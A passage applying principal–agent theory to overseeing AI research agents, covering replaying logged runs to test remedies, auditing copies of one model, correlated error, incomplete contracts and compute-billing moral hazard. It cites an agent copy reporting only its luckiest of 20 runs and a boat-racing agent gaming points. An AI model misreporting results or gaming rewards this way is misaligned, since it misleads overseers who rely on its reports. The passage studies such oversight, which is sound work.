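Unlike an employer with people, a funder can keep a complete log of what an AI agent does, restart it from just before it went wrong and change one thing. Suppose the tuner abandons its plan in eight of 20 restarts with the practice score visible, and in one of 20 with it hidden. If hiding the score made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of hiding it would occur only about 1% of the time. The funder can therefore test a remedy before adopting it. The same test wouldn't work on a person, who would remember the first attempt.

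An audit finding is also more useful when the agents are copies of one model. If an auditor catches one copy reporting only the luckiest of 20 runs, the funder should search the logs of every other copy for the same pattern, and a single correction may fix them all. The same finding about a human scientist would be weak evidence about the scientist's colleagues.

If the auditor misses a flaw, every copy of the agent may repeat it, which *Human-Guided Agentic Research* calls correlated error. Research agents built on one model can share mistakes, just as auditors can, so ten copies that get the same result may protect against a shared mistake little better than one does. A funder should therefore give some of the work to a different model or a person.

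### Does the theory of contracts apply?

Economists developed principal–agent theory for people who have their own interests before anyone hires them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) acknowledges that an AI agent seems different because its designer chooses its goal. In principle, the agent has the same goal as its designer, so it should need no incentive to behave well.

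They argue that a conflict arises anyway, because no designer can write down everything that matters. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the boat circled the same targets without finishing the race. Contracts between people have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. If a contract requires peas to be delivered on Tuesday, everybody understands that a hurricane might excuse a late delivery, even if the contract doesn't mention hurricanes. An AI agent may not fill the gaps this way. Once training has given it a goal that differs from its designer's, the two can work against each other, as an employer and employee can.

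Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that principal–agent theory applies whenever one agent delegates to another, because the second agent has information the first lacks and may have different goals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise compares the general problem of giving AI the right aims to a principal–agent problem.

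Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend treating AI agents as rational players who weigh payment against effort, and expect this to become more accurate as models improve. They admit that the argument partly conflates an agent with the company that provides it. As evidence, they cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which got worse at complex tasks after the company let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. That shows a company economising, but it is weak evidence that the model was trying to save money.

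The theory applies much more directly to the company. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that billing by computational effort creates a severe moral hazard, because the seller has a reason to act against the buyer's interests in ways the buyer can't see. A funder can respond with an ordinary contract. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment with older models in which the buyer wanted the provider to use its best model. Under the best contract, the buyer paid three cents for a long answer without inspecting it, and 47 cents for a short answer if an inspection found it good. The buyer did 14% better than with the next-best simple contract.

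Hidden actions, private information and lucky results cause trouble whatever the agent's motives are, so the case for audits doesn't depend on the agent being selfish. The theory's predictions about bonuses and threats are less reliable for the agent itself, because they depend on how its training has shaped its response to them. A funder can measure that response by running copies of the agent with and without the reward and comparing what they do.
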